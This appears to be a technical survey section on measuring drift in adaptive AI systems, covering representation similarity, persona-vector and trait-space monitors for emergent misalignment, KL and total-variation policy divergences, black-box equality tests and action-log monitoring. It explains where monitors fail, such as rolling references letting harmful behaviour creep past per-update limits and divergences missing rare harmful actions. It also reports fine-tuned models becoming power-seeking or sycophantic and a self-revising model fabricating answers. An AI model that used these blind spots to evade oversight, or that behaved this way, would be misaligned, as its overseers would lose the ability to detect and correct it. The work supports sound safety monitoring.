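*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures. Two of its six tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual outputs. The other four use models whose differences are known in advance, such as networks trained on correct or random labels. No measure was best overall. CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Data preparation also mattered. Two Procrustes measures that differ only in whether they rescale the activations picked up substantially different properties.

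In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) used the same benchmark to test new measures that combine several layers, including AD-CKA. The figures below are rank correlations for two language models, BERT and the larger SmolLM2. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking pairs of models by the measure gives exactly the same order as ranking them by behaviour.

| Measure | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Outputs, BERT | Outputs, SmolLM2 |
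|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Each figure is based on 45 pairs drawn from ten models, so anything below about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. AD-CKA does better in three of the four columns, but Khandait and Gerken found that the best choice of layers depends on the test. Layers spread through the network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. On a harder benchmark, where the target is accuracy on unusual inputs, CKA and Procrustes distance both stayed below 0.25, while AD-CKA reached 0.41.

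These results apply only partly to system drift. The models in the two prediction tests differ in their random seeds, so their units don't correspond, and a measure has to handle that mismatch before it can detect other differences. For successive versions of one adaptive system, plain L2 distance between matching units is a reasonable candidate, but it isn't among the 24 measures. The benchmarks still give good reason to distrust any single CKA value as a measure of behavioural change.

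### Comparing clouds of activations

All four measures need activations from both versions of the model on the same inputs. An operator may not have these, for instance after keeping last month's activations from live traffic but not the requests that produced them. The operator can then treat each version's activations as a cloud of points and measure the distance between the two clouds.

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. In the rotation example, the shortest total movement takes (2, 0) to (1, 0), (0, 1) to (0, 2), and the other two points symmetrically. Each point moves 1, so the distance is 1, less than half the mean L2 distance of 2.12.

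Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are. Its square is the average of k within the first cloud, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If k is the dot product, MMD is the distance between the clouds' means, which is 0 here because both are centred on the origin. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which gives lower scores to points farther apart, MMD is about 0.34. The width matters a lot because real differences are hard to detect if it is very large or very small compared with the distances in the data.

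Discarding the pairs loses information. If training swapped the activations of harmful and harmless requests, and there were equal numbers of each, the clouds before and after training would be identical. Wasserstein distance and MMD would both be 0, but a frozen safety classifier would get every request wrong. On live traffic, the cloud also moves when users ask for different things, which mixes data drift with representation drift. A paired comparison is better when probe inputs are available.

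Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, track the Wasserstein distance on embeddings of a model's responses. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four parts:

- half the cosine distance between the embeddings of the current response and the original one (weight 0.38)
- the 1-Wasserstein distance between the baseline and recent response embeddings (0.29)
- changes in format, such as length and the presence of code blocks (0.21)
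- changes in word frequencies (0.12)

The weights come from a small calibration set with human labels, and the process stops if the index exceeds a calibrated threshold of 0.44. Across 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, each with up to 20 rounds of revision, the index averaged between 0.32 and 0.36 in each domain.

The cosine part cannot trigger the alarm alone, because its largest possible value, 1, adds only 0.38 to the index. A response whose embedding is at right angles to the original adds 0.19. The Wasserstein part has no stated upper limit, so its influence depends on the scale of the embeddings. In the truthfulness tasks, Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their constraints, more than half of them fabrications, while the average index stayed below the threshold.

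SAHOO is also weak evidence about systems that learn. Each round of "improvement" gives the model a new prompt and leaves its weights fixed. The model's representation drift on a fixed set of probe inputs would therefore be 0, so the index measures changes in the responses, not in the model. Some of the reported results also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the size of the calibration set as both 6 and 18 tasks.

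### Movement along a named direction

A large distance between activations doesn't show what has changed. If evaluators know which direction in the activations corresponds to, say, flattery, they can measure movement along that direction alone. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a persona vector. An evaluator prompts the model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to show the opposite. A second model scores the responses, and the evaluator keeps only coherent ones that express the intended trait. The persona vector v is the mean activation over the responses that show the trait minus the mean over those that show the opposite. As a check, the evaluator adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes,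 which should make the trait stronger. Drift along the direction is then (h̄(t2) − h̄(t1))·v/‖v‖, where h̄ is the mean activation over the probe inputs. Because h̄ is an average, a rise on some inputs can cancel a fall on others.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of such monitoring in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used a simpler method, reading the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. To find a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they combined ten instructions with 30 questions. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on seven datasets, some harmless and some containing material such as bad medical advice. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded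 the shift along all seven directions. They divided each shift by the length of the model's original mean activation, because that length differed about 80-fold between models.

Most of the movement followed one combination of traits (less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking), which accounted for 78.6% of the variance. But how far a model moved in this direction was not enough to tell whether it was dangerous. Two runs of the same Llama model both moved by about 0.49, but 4.0% of responses to test questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 29.2% after training on subtle misinformation.

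The pattern across all seven directions was much more informative. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a model on four datasets to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts, then tested it as a monitor on the other three. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its measured misalignment rate was above 6%. The monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the 251 safe ones (about five). It outperformed monitors built on single numbers, including the length of the overall activation shift and the size of the weight update.

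This result comes from models that learned through low-rank adapters. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the size of the shift levelled off within ten steps and stopped indicating how far misalignment had progressed. They expect a monitor to need recalibration after a change of architecture, training method or training length, and an adaptive system may well train for longer than any of their runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that neither the work by Nghiem and colleagues nor the persona-vector work reports a null test, which would show how large the readings get when nothing of concern has happened.

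There is only modest evidence that internal measures give earlier warning than behaviour. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its flag at or before the point where measured misalignment crossed the threshold, and *A Calibrated Instrument* describes the two signals as arriving at about the same time. The monitor's clearer advantage is that it takes less work to run. It uses 115 prompts, with no responses to write or grade, so it can run at every checkpoint, and the full behavioural tests can be kept for when it raises a flag.

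A model's position along a direction in its activations depends on the conversation as well as the weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied a direction that separates a model's usual helpful-assistant character from other personas, and found that the model's position depended most strongly on the latest user message. Requests for bounded tasks kept it near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about its inner experience moved it away. An operator who measures the position in live chats could mistake a change in users for a change in the model, so drift measurements need a fixed set of prompts.

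The direction that represents a trait can also move. A persona vector extracted from the released version stays fixed, so if the trait's direction rotated by 90 degrees, the old vector would no longer detect the trait, even if the trait was as strong as before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed persona vectors through the initial training of a 7-billion-weight model. The earliest vectors they could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a shift of length 1 along the final direction would register as 0.3 on the early one. The early vectors could still steer the finished model towards the trait. Most of the rotation happened early, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stayed close, which suggests that the much smaller updates after release would rotate a direction slowly. An operator can check for rotation by extracting the vector again from the current version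 and taking its cosine with the old one. With the method of Nghiem and colleagues, this takes 300 short runs per trait.

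## Policy drift: divergences between distributions over actions

Changes in weights and activations matter to users only if they change what the system does. Policy drift measures this change in behavior directly. In a given situation, the reference snapshot assigns probability p(a) to each possible action a, and the current version assigns it probability q(a). A divergence summarizes the difference between these two distributions as a single number.

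Suppose a customer-service agent can answer a question, ask for more details or issue a refund. It took these actions with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before an update and takes them with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) afterwards.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(p(a) − q(a)) | 0.100 | 1 |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) | 0.039 | none |
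| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)) | 0.046 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 | 0.010 | ln 2, about 0.693 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved between actions, here 0.1 from answering to refunding. It also determines how well someone who knows both policies can tell from a single action which one produced it. If a coin toss picks the policy, their best guess is right (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% of the time.

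KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities. Forward KL takes the average under the old policy, which gives 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.108 − 0.069 = 0.039 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reverse KL inverts the ratio and takes the average under the new policy. Authors differ in which direction they call forward, so a reported KL value is ambiguous unless they write out the order.

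Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the midpoint between them, (0.65, 0.2, 0.15), and averages the two results. It is symmetric and always finite. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1 and the value here 0.015.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), whichever direction of KL we use. A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation, but KL can be large even when total variation is small. In this example, the bounds are √(0.039/2) = 0.139 and √(0.046/2) = 0.152, and the actual total variation is 0.10. Once KL reaches 2, the bound is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

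### Lost and new behaviour

KL is infinite if the policy in the numerator gives some probability to an action that the other policy never takes. Suppose an agent starts using a tool it never used before, and its action probabilities move from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.7, 0.29, 0.01). Reverse KL is infinite, although forward KL is only 0.010, total variation is 0.01 and Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0035.

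A language model gives every token some probability, so in theory its KL stays finite. Zeros appear in practice because many operators cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, or estimate probabilities from counts in which an action never came up. Operators usually replace the zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on that number. In the example, reverse KL is about 0.08 if the replacement is one in a million and 0.15 if it is one in a billion.

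Forward KL is also better at detecting behaviour that has disappeared, and reverse KL at detecting behaviour that is new. If a model used to add a safety warning to half of its responses and now adds one to only 1 in 1,000, forward KL is 2.76 and reverse KL is 0.69. If the change went the other way, the values would swap.

### When a rare harmful action becomes ten times as likely

Suppose the probability of a harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files, rises from 0.001 to 0.01, while the relative probabilities of the agent's other actions stay the same. Total variation is 0.009, forward KL 0.007, reverse KL 0.014 and Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.002. All four are smaller than in the refund example, where the change might be harmless. Yet an agent that takes a million actions a day would take the harmful one 10,000 times on average instead of 1,000.

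All of these measures respond weakly when an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, because they weight a change by how much probability is involved. Reverse KL is the most sensitive, since it multiplies ln 10 by the new probability, but that probability is still only 0.01. A limit on reverse KL doesn't help much unless it is very tight. A limit of 0.1 would let this action rise to about 3.7%, 37 times its original rate.

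Rare critical actions need to be counted separately. If the rate of a harmful action rises from 0.001 to 0.01, we would expect one case in 1,000 trials before the rise and ten after it. An alarm set at four or more cases would go off by chance about 2% of the time at the old rate and would miss the tenfold rise about 1% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 takes more trials, about 3,000 without a single case. For a specific action, such as a particular tool call, an operator who can read the model's probabilities can look up the action's probability in each situation without waiting for it to happen.

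*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes between two successive versions. An evaluator runs both versions on the same requests and records whether each one answered, abstained, escalated or authorised an action. Someone then inspects the requests on which the outcome type changed. This method separates a change from "escalate" to "authorise" from harmless rewording, but only if the evaluator counts each kind of change separately. It misses cases where a harmful answer replaces a harmless one, because both are recorded as answers.

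### From a small weight change to KL

For small updates, KL can be calculated from the change in the weights. Let Δθ be that change, and write the new log-probability of an action as a Taylor expansion around the old weights:

ln q(a) ≈ ln p(a) + Δθᵀg(a) + ½ Δθᵀ H(a) Δθ

Here g(a) is the gradient of ln p(a) with respect to the weights and H(a) is its matrix of second derivatives. Forward KL is the average of ln p(a) − ln q(a) under p. The average of g(a) is Σ p(a) · ∇p(a)/p(a) = Σ ∇p(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. This removes the first-order term and leaves

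KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is minus the average of H(a). It also equals the average of g(a)g(a)ᵀ. Reverse KL has the same approximation, as the two directions differ only from the third order on.

The square root of ΔθᵀFΔθ is the Fisher-weighted norm mentioned earlier for weight drift. For a large model, F would have billions of rows and columns, but ΔθᵀFΔθ can be estimated without building F. It is the average of (Δθᵀg(a))² over actions drawn from the old policy, so the estimate needs only a sample of those actions and their gradients.

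In the toy recommender, the approximation is accurate for a small change in the weight w1 but too high for a large one. For the sport reader, F for w1 is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. Raising w1 from 1 to 1.1 gives an approximate KL of 0.00098, and the exact forward value is 0.00097. Raising it to 2, as the updates did, gives 0.098, compared with exact values of 0.083 forward and 0.067 reverse. For the politics reader, F is zero because w1 does not affect that reader's score.

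KL grows with the square of a small weight change, so doubling the change without altering its direction roughly quadruples KL but only doubles total variation.

### Per token and per sequence

A language model's action can be the next token or a whole response. The number of possible responses is far too large to list, but KL has a chain rule. The KL between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, where the first distribution in the formula supplies the text:

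KL(q‖p) = E over y from q [ Σ_t KL( q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

x is the prompt and y_<t is the response up to token t. Dividing by the length of the response gives KL per token.

The direction of the KL divergence therefore determines which model generates the text. To estimate reverse KL, the evaluator samples responses from the new model and scores them under both models. To estimate forward KL, the evaluator samples from the old model instead. The evaluator can store the old model's responses once and reuse them for every later version, but they provide little information about new kinds of response. If one in 100 of the new model's responses opens with a sentence that the old model would never generate, the old responses contain no such openings, so the evaluator never scores the text that follows them.

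Davion and Rui measured policy drift in the 27 adapters described earlier. For each held-out prompt, they had the trained model write a response, ran the trained and original models over it, and calculated KL(trained‖original) over the full vocabulary at every token. They report the sum per response and the average per token.

The adapters ranked quite differently by KL per token than by total KL per response, with a rank correlation of −0.148 between the two. An adapter trained on worked demonstrations for logic puzzles had the highest KL per token in the study, 4.10 nats, but its responses were only five tokens long, so its total was 20.6 nats. An adapter for mathematics had 0.09 nats per token but a total of 40.4, because its responses averaged 553 tokens. For the logic adapter, the trained and original models' response lengths did not overlap, so much of the drift is probably a switch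 from long explanations to bare answers.

Both the sum and the average of the per-token divergences depend on response length. The sum grows as responses get longer, while the average can hide an important change. If the divergence is 5 nats at one token in a 500-token response and zero at the rest, the average is 0.01 nats, even if that token determines whether the model agrees to help with something dangerous. Also reporting the largest per-token divergence would reveal this change.

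Davion and Rui also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Their figures therefore describe one response per prompt and do not estimate the full sequence KL, because the chain rule requires text sampled from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model begins 60% of its responses with "Yes" and 40% with "No", and training has changed only what comes after "No". Greedy decoding always follows "Yes" and would give a KL of zero.

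### Estimating KL from samples

An evaluator who can see only the probability of each token actually written can still estimate KL. The simplest way is to sample responses from the new model and average ln q(y) − ln p(y). The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because individual values are often negative. In the refund example, the three possible values are −0.154, 0 and 0.693. Their mean is 0.046 and their standard deviation is 0.33, so a standard error of 0.005 requires about 4,300 samples.

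Averaging r − 1 − ln r instead, where r = p(y)/q(y), lowers the standard deviation to 0.074, so about 220 samples are enough. Each value is also at least zero. If q covers every response that p can give, r averages exactly 1 under q, so the added r − 1 averages zero and the mean is still 0.046. The gain may not carry over to long responses, because r is the product of one ratio per token and can occasionally be very large.

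Estimating a policy from n actions and putting the observed frequencies straight into the KL formula gives a positive result even if the policy hasn't changed, on average about (k − 1)/(2n) for k possible actions. With three actions and 50 observations, that is 0.02, almost half of the true reverse KL in the refund example. The error can be much larger in small samples, as in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend. One of its measures was the population stability index, which is forward KL plus reverse KL and would be 0.085 for the refund example. With five responses in each half of the data, the median index was 0.63, even though the whole collection took only 36 minutes and another test found no drift.

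### Tests from outside

Outsiders can usually see only the text a model returns to their prompts, not its weights, activations or full probabilities. The model name shown on an interface doesn't reliably identify which model is running. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same interface name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.

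Simply counting how often the old and new answers differ is misleading, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same input even when it hasn't changed. Two draws from the old refund policy differ 46% of the time, only slightly less than the 52% for one draw from the old policy and one from the new. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that even in a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with far more stable answers, two answers from the same version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

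*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) corrects for this with maximum mean discrepancy. For single actions, the statistic depends on the probability that two draws agree. This is 0.54 within the old refund policy, 0.44 within the new one and 0.48 between them, so the statistic is 0.54 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.02. For longer text, the paper counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. To find how large the statistic gets by chance, it shuffles the responses between the two groups many times or simulates fresh samples from the reference.

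With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The second result is encouraging for monitoring adaptive systems, which may learn from one kind of request and change how they respond to others.

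Matching by position can miss changes in how words are combined. Suppose a model used to say "yes, safe" and "no, unsafe" equally often, and now says "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the statistic is zero, even though the old and new models have no response in common. The statistic is also only moderately related to performance, accounting for about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy on a coding benchmark differed between versions of the audited models.

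Some interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the 5 to 20 log-probabilities returned. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of the hardware and other users' traffic, so the method compares averages over repeated requests from two dates. On a benchmark of small modifications to open models, the method separated changed from unchanged models better than the position-matching test did (0.915 against 0.670, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $146.

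They then followed 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. The method probably also misses slow drift, because it compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, and a model that changes a little every day may never differ much from the day before. Low-rank adapters were also hard for every method in the benchmark to detect. In the smallest model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full training.

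In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. They get a similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", unusual prompts for which two tokens are tied for most likely, and setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, as low as possible. Suppose an update raises the score of one of the tied tokens by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough to detect the change.

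The same theory also relates the Fisher matrix to the number of samples a test needs. For small changes, the power of the best possible test on n samples depends only on n · ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is about 2n · KL by the approximation above. Catching 95% of changes with 5% false alarms then takes about 5.4/KL samples, or around 140 for a KL of 0.039 and 5,400 for a KL of 0.001. These figures assume that the tester knows both distributions in advance. A real tester doesn't know them and needs more samples. Border inputs reduce the number needed because they make KL very large on those prompts.

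Border inputs are poor for measuring the size of drift because total variation on one can jump from 0 to 0.5 after a single training step that no user would notice. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog directly corroborated one of them, a swap to an entirely different model. An outsider could not have told from the alarm alone whether the change was a swap or a minor adjustment.

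Estimating how far a system has moved matters more for adaptive systems than for the supposedly fixed models that equality tests target. A system that updates every few hours is already known to have changed, and any equality test will detect the change given enough samples. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the change when the tester has a trusted reference with known probabilities. It sends each of 12 prompts 50 times, sorts the answers into categories, estimates reverse KL, and subtracts the value that sampling error alone would produce. The result was −0.0007 for the official endpoint of a DeepSeek model and between 0.12 and 0.57 for six third-party endpoints.

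To keep the estimate stable, they merge any category that the reference would produce less than once in 50 requests. Merging can lower KL but never raise it. In the refund example, merging "ask for details" with "refund" cuts reverse KL from 0.046 to 0.023. This gives a cautious estimate of overall drift, but the rare categories that are merged may include the actions that matter most for safety.

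Wu and colleagues also report a second measure, because an average can hide occasional large deviations. They sample 20 runs of 500 tokens from each endpoint and measure how surprising each run is under the reference model. They caution that this is not an estimate of KL. Average surprise minus the reference model's average surprise on its own output equals reverse KL plus the change in entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), and the two can cancel. If the refund agent moved from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.771, 0, 0.229), its actions would be no more surprising under the old policy on average than before, even though reverse KL would be 0.26 and refunds would have more than doubled.

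All of these comparisons need the earlier model or a record of its outputs. An outsider who didn't collect responses or log-probabilities at the time can't get them later unless the developer still serves the old version. *DiFR* (2025) also describes the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, this test takes one response from the interface and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model, then checks whether the interface's responses rank evenly among the local ones. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor trusted with the snapshot could run it.

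### Drift in action logs

Many agents log every tool they call, so an operator can compare how often an agent uses each tool now with how often it did in an earlier period. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) does this with Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the operator approves an agent, the method stores the tool frequencies from the agent's first 50 steps and never updates them. The full score is 0.40 times the divergence from these stored frequencies, plus 0.35 times the average risk rating of the tools used, plus 0.25 times the change in how deeply the agent delegates tasks to other agents.

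Fernandez argues mainly that checking each action against a list of rules cannot reveal this kind of drift. If every tool in two logs is permitted, both logs pass, however different the frequencies are. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that each action is checked separately. The assumption excludes rules that depend on several actions, such as "no more than ten emails an hour".

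In a 300-step simulation, the agent gradually moved from mostly reading data to mostly writing and sending it. The share of "send" actions rose from 6% to 38%, but the rules detected no violation. The combined score rose from 0.15 to 0.22 and crossed the alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began.

The experiments show that the score can respond to drift, but they are weak evidence that it would work in deployment. The simulated agents had no forbidden tools to call, so they could not have committed any violations. A later test used a real agent framework but a mock language model. The score is also well above zero before any drift, partly because it includes the risk rating, which is an average rather than a measure of change. But the divergence itself was already 0.15 for the first 50 steps, when the agent was behaving as approved, and only 0.24 for the last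 50.

Action frequencies in logs depend on both the agent's policy and the situations it meets. If an agent runs code in 50% of programming requests and 1% of other requests, and programming grows from 10% to 50% of its requests, the overall rate of running code rises from 5.9% to 25.5% even though the policy hasn't changed. Recording the type of each request along with the action lets an operator compare frequencies within each type, which removes much of the effect of this data drift, and replaying fixed probe inputs removes it entirely.

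Frequencies also ignore order. An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email uses the same two tools as one that sends the email first, but only the first agent could have leaked the file. Counting pairs of consecutive actions would distinguish them. With six tools, though, there are 36 possible pairs, so the operator needs a much longer log to tell a real divergence from sampling error.

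## Choosing the reference snapshot, the interval and the probe inputs

Before calculating a divergence, an operator has to choose which earlier version to compare the system with, how often to measure and which inputs to run. These choices can make the same system appear almost unchanged or greatly changed.

### Fixed and rolling references

A fixed reference is a single stored version, normally the one testers evaluated, and the operator compares every later version with it. A rolling reference is the version just before the latest update.

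Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund in 10% of cases, and every update raises this by half a percentage point. The operator uses a rolling reference, comparing each new version with the one before it, and rejects any update with a total variation above 0.01. Every update passes because the total variation is only 0.005. After 100 updates, the agent issues refunds in 60% of cases, and its total variation from the evaluated version is 0.5. At Composer's fastest pace of one update every five hours, this would take about three weeks.

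Drug regulators call a similar problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, the approved drugs can get steadily worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored the software on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on one score and at most 0.05 worse on the other. Each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one score and 0.0125 better on the other, and the score that fell alternated from one version to the next. Every two approvals therefore lowered both scores by 0.0125. When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, both scores ended significantly below their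 starting values.

In their second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Using the original version as a fixed reference worked about as poorly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the later gains and still beat the original. The rolling reference gave the best average performance. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far, which prevented the creep in the first simulation. But their guarantees assume a constant patient population, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees fail if the data change over time.

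Measuring drift also calls for both a fixed and a rolling reference. The fixed one shows how far the system has moved from the version in the safety report, but it can make a sudden change look like an improvement. If an agent's refund rate had risen from 10% to 60% and one update then cut it to 30%, the distance from the original would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, while a rolling reference would show a sudden change of 0.3.

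### Adding up many small changes

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A, B and C give an action probabilities p, q and r, then abs(p − r) ≤ abs(p − q) + abs(q − r). Summing over all actions and halving gives the inequality for total variation. The inequality also holds for the average over a set of probe inputs, if the set stays the same.

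An operator can therefore add up the total variations of successive updates to get an upper bound on the total drift. The sum is a path length, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that this can never be smaller than the displacement if the measure is a metric. In the refund example, the bound is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is also the true distance because every update went in the same direction. If half of the updates had undone the other half, the bound would still be 0.5 but the true distance would be 0. A limit of 0.01 per update gives a bound of 1 after 100 updates, which doesn't restrict the total drift because total variation can't exceed 1 anyway.

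KL values don't add up in this way. In the refund example, the 100 KL values between neighbouring versions sum to about 0.0065, but the forward KL from the first version to the last is 0.55, about 85 times as large. KL grows with the square of a small change, so a hundred equal steps in one direction produce roughly 10,000 times the KL of one step, while the KL values of the separate steps sum to only 100 times that of one step. An operator who has only KL values can use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation of each step by √(KL/2), and add up the bounds. In the example they sum to 0.56, a valid upper bound on the total variation of 0.5 between the first and last versions.

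*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the same kind of addition when the tasks change as well as the agent. Suppose each accepted update raises the agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at least 0.02 on the current tasks. If the mix of tasks then shifts by a total variation of 0.03, the shift can lower the average score by up to 0.03. After ten rounds, the lower bound on the total change is 10 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −0.1, so the agent could score lower than at the start even though every update improved its score when it was accepted.

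### How often to measure

Short intervals make it hard to tell small changes from noise. If an operator estimates the refund rate from 1,000 logged actions before an update and 1,000 after it, the two estimates will differ by about 0.011 on average even if the policy hasn't changed. That is about twice the true change in a policy that shifts by 0.005 per update. Adding up 100 of these differences for an unchanged policy would give about 1.1, which is more than the largest possible total variation distance. Comparing versions ten updates apart helps, because the true change is then 0.05. Reading the model's probabilities directly on fixed probe inputs removes this sampling noise, but measurements at short intervals will still include small movements that the next update reverses.

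Long intervals can miss drift that reverses between measurements. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in flight records. In the first two weeks, the flights changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little from one week to the next. These are changes in data, but a system that keeps learning from such data could follow the same cycle. If its policy moved by 0.2 every weekend and returned by Monday, weekly measurements on Mondays would show no drift, though weekend users would have used a noticeably different system.

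Infrequent measurement also makes it harder to find the cause of drift. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained small models on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task, they measured the KL from the original model on a fixed reference set. For a Qwen model, it was 0.469 after the first task, 0.371 after the second and 3.269 after the third. With only a measurement at the end, they couldn't have known that most of the change came with the arithmetic. Subtracting each measurement from the next doesn't give the drift within a stage, though, because the result for the second stage would be −0.098, and KL between two versions is never negative.

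When the evidence comes from logs, the operator also has to decide how much of the log to treat as "before" and how much as "after". *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) warns that small windows may cause false alarms and large ones may miss real changes. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the apparent drift is a product of the windows chosen. In their example, the mean of a variable rises steadily from 0 to 10. If we split the record in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only 5.

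A reference window can also keep its starting point and grow as new data arrives, as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes. This can understate gradual drift because the reference comes to include drifted data. Pooling all the refund agent's actions since release would give a refund rate of about 35%, so the latest version would seem to have moved by 0.25 instead of 0.5. Stored snapshots avoid these problems because each one captures the system at a single moment. The operator can also use the same probe inputs to compare the current version with yesterday's, last week's and the evaluated one.

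### Renewing a fixed reference

Some training methods regularly replace their reference for a purpose other than measuring drift. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL from a reference policy keeps the model from changing too fast. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that this penalty could come to dominate training and hold back useful changes, so it replaced the reference with a recent snapshot, particularly when test scores fell or stopped improving. Scores then improved further, although some of the resets came with other changes, such as new training data. In a cleaner comparison, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference worked better than keeping the original one and gradually weakening the penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025)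 refreshes the reference after a set number of steps.

A training reference of this kind is unsuitable for measuring drift from the tested version, because each reset returns the measured distance to zero without changing the model's behaviour. The operator needs to keep a separate snapshot for measurement and should replace it only after testers have evaluated a newer version as thoroughly as the old one. A large distance from this snapshot is a reason to carry out that evaluation.

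Renewing the reference snapshot becomes more useful as total variation approaches 1, because the measure can then rise only slightly if the system drifts further. Webb and colleagues show that total variation never falls as more variables are included, so many small differences can bring it close to 1. Similarly, in long responses from a language model, a slight change at every token can leave almost no overlap between the distributions over whole responses.

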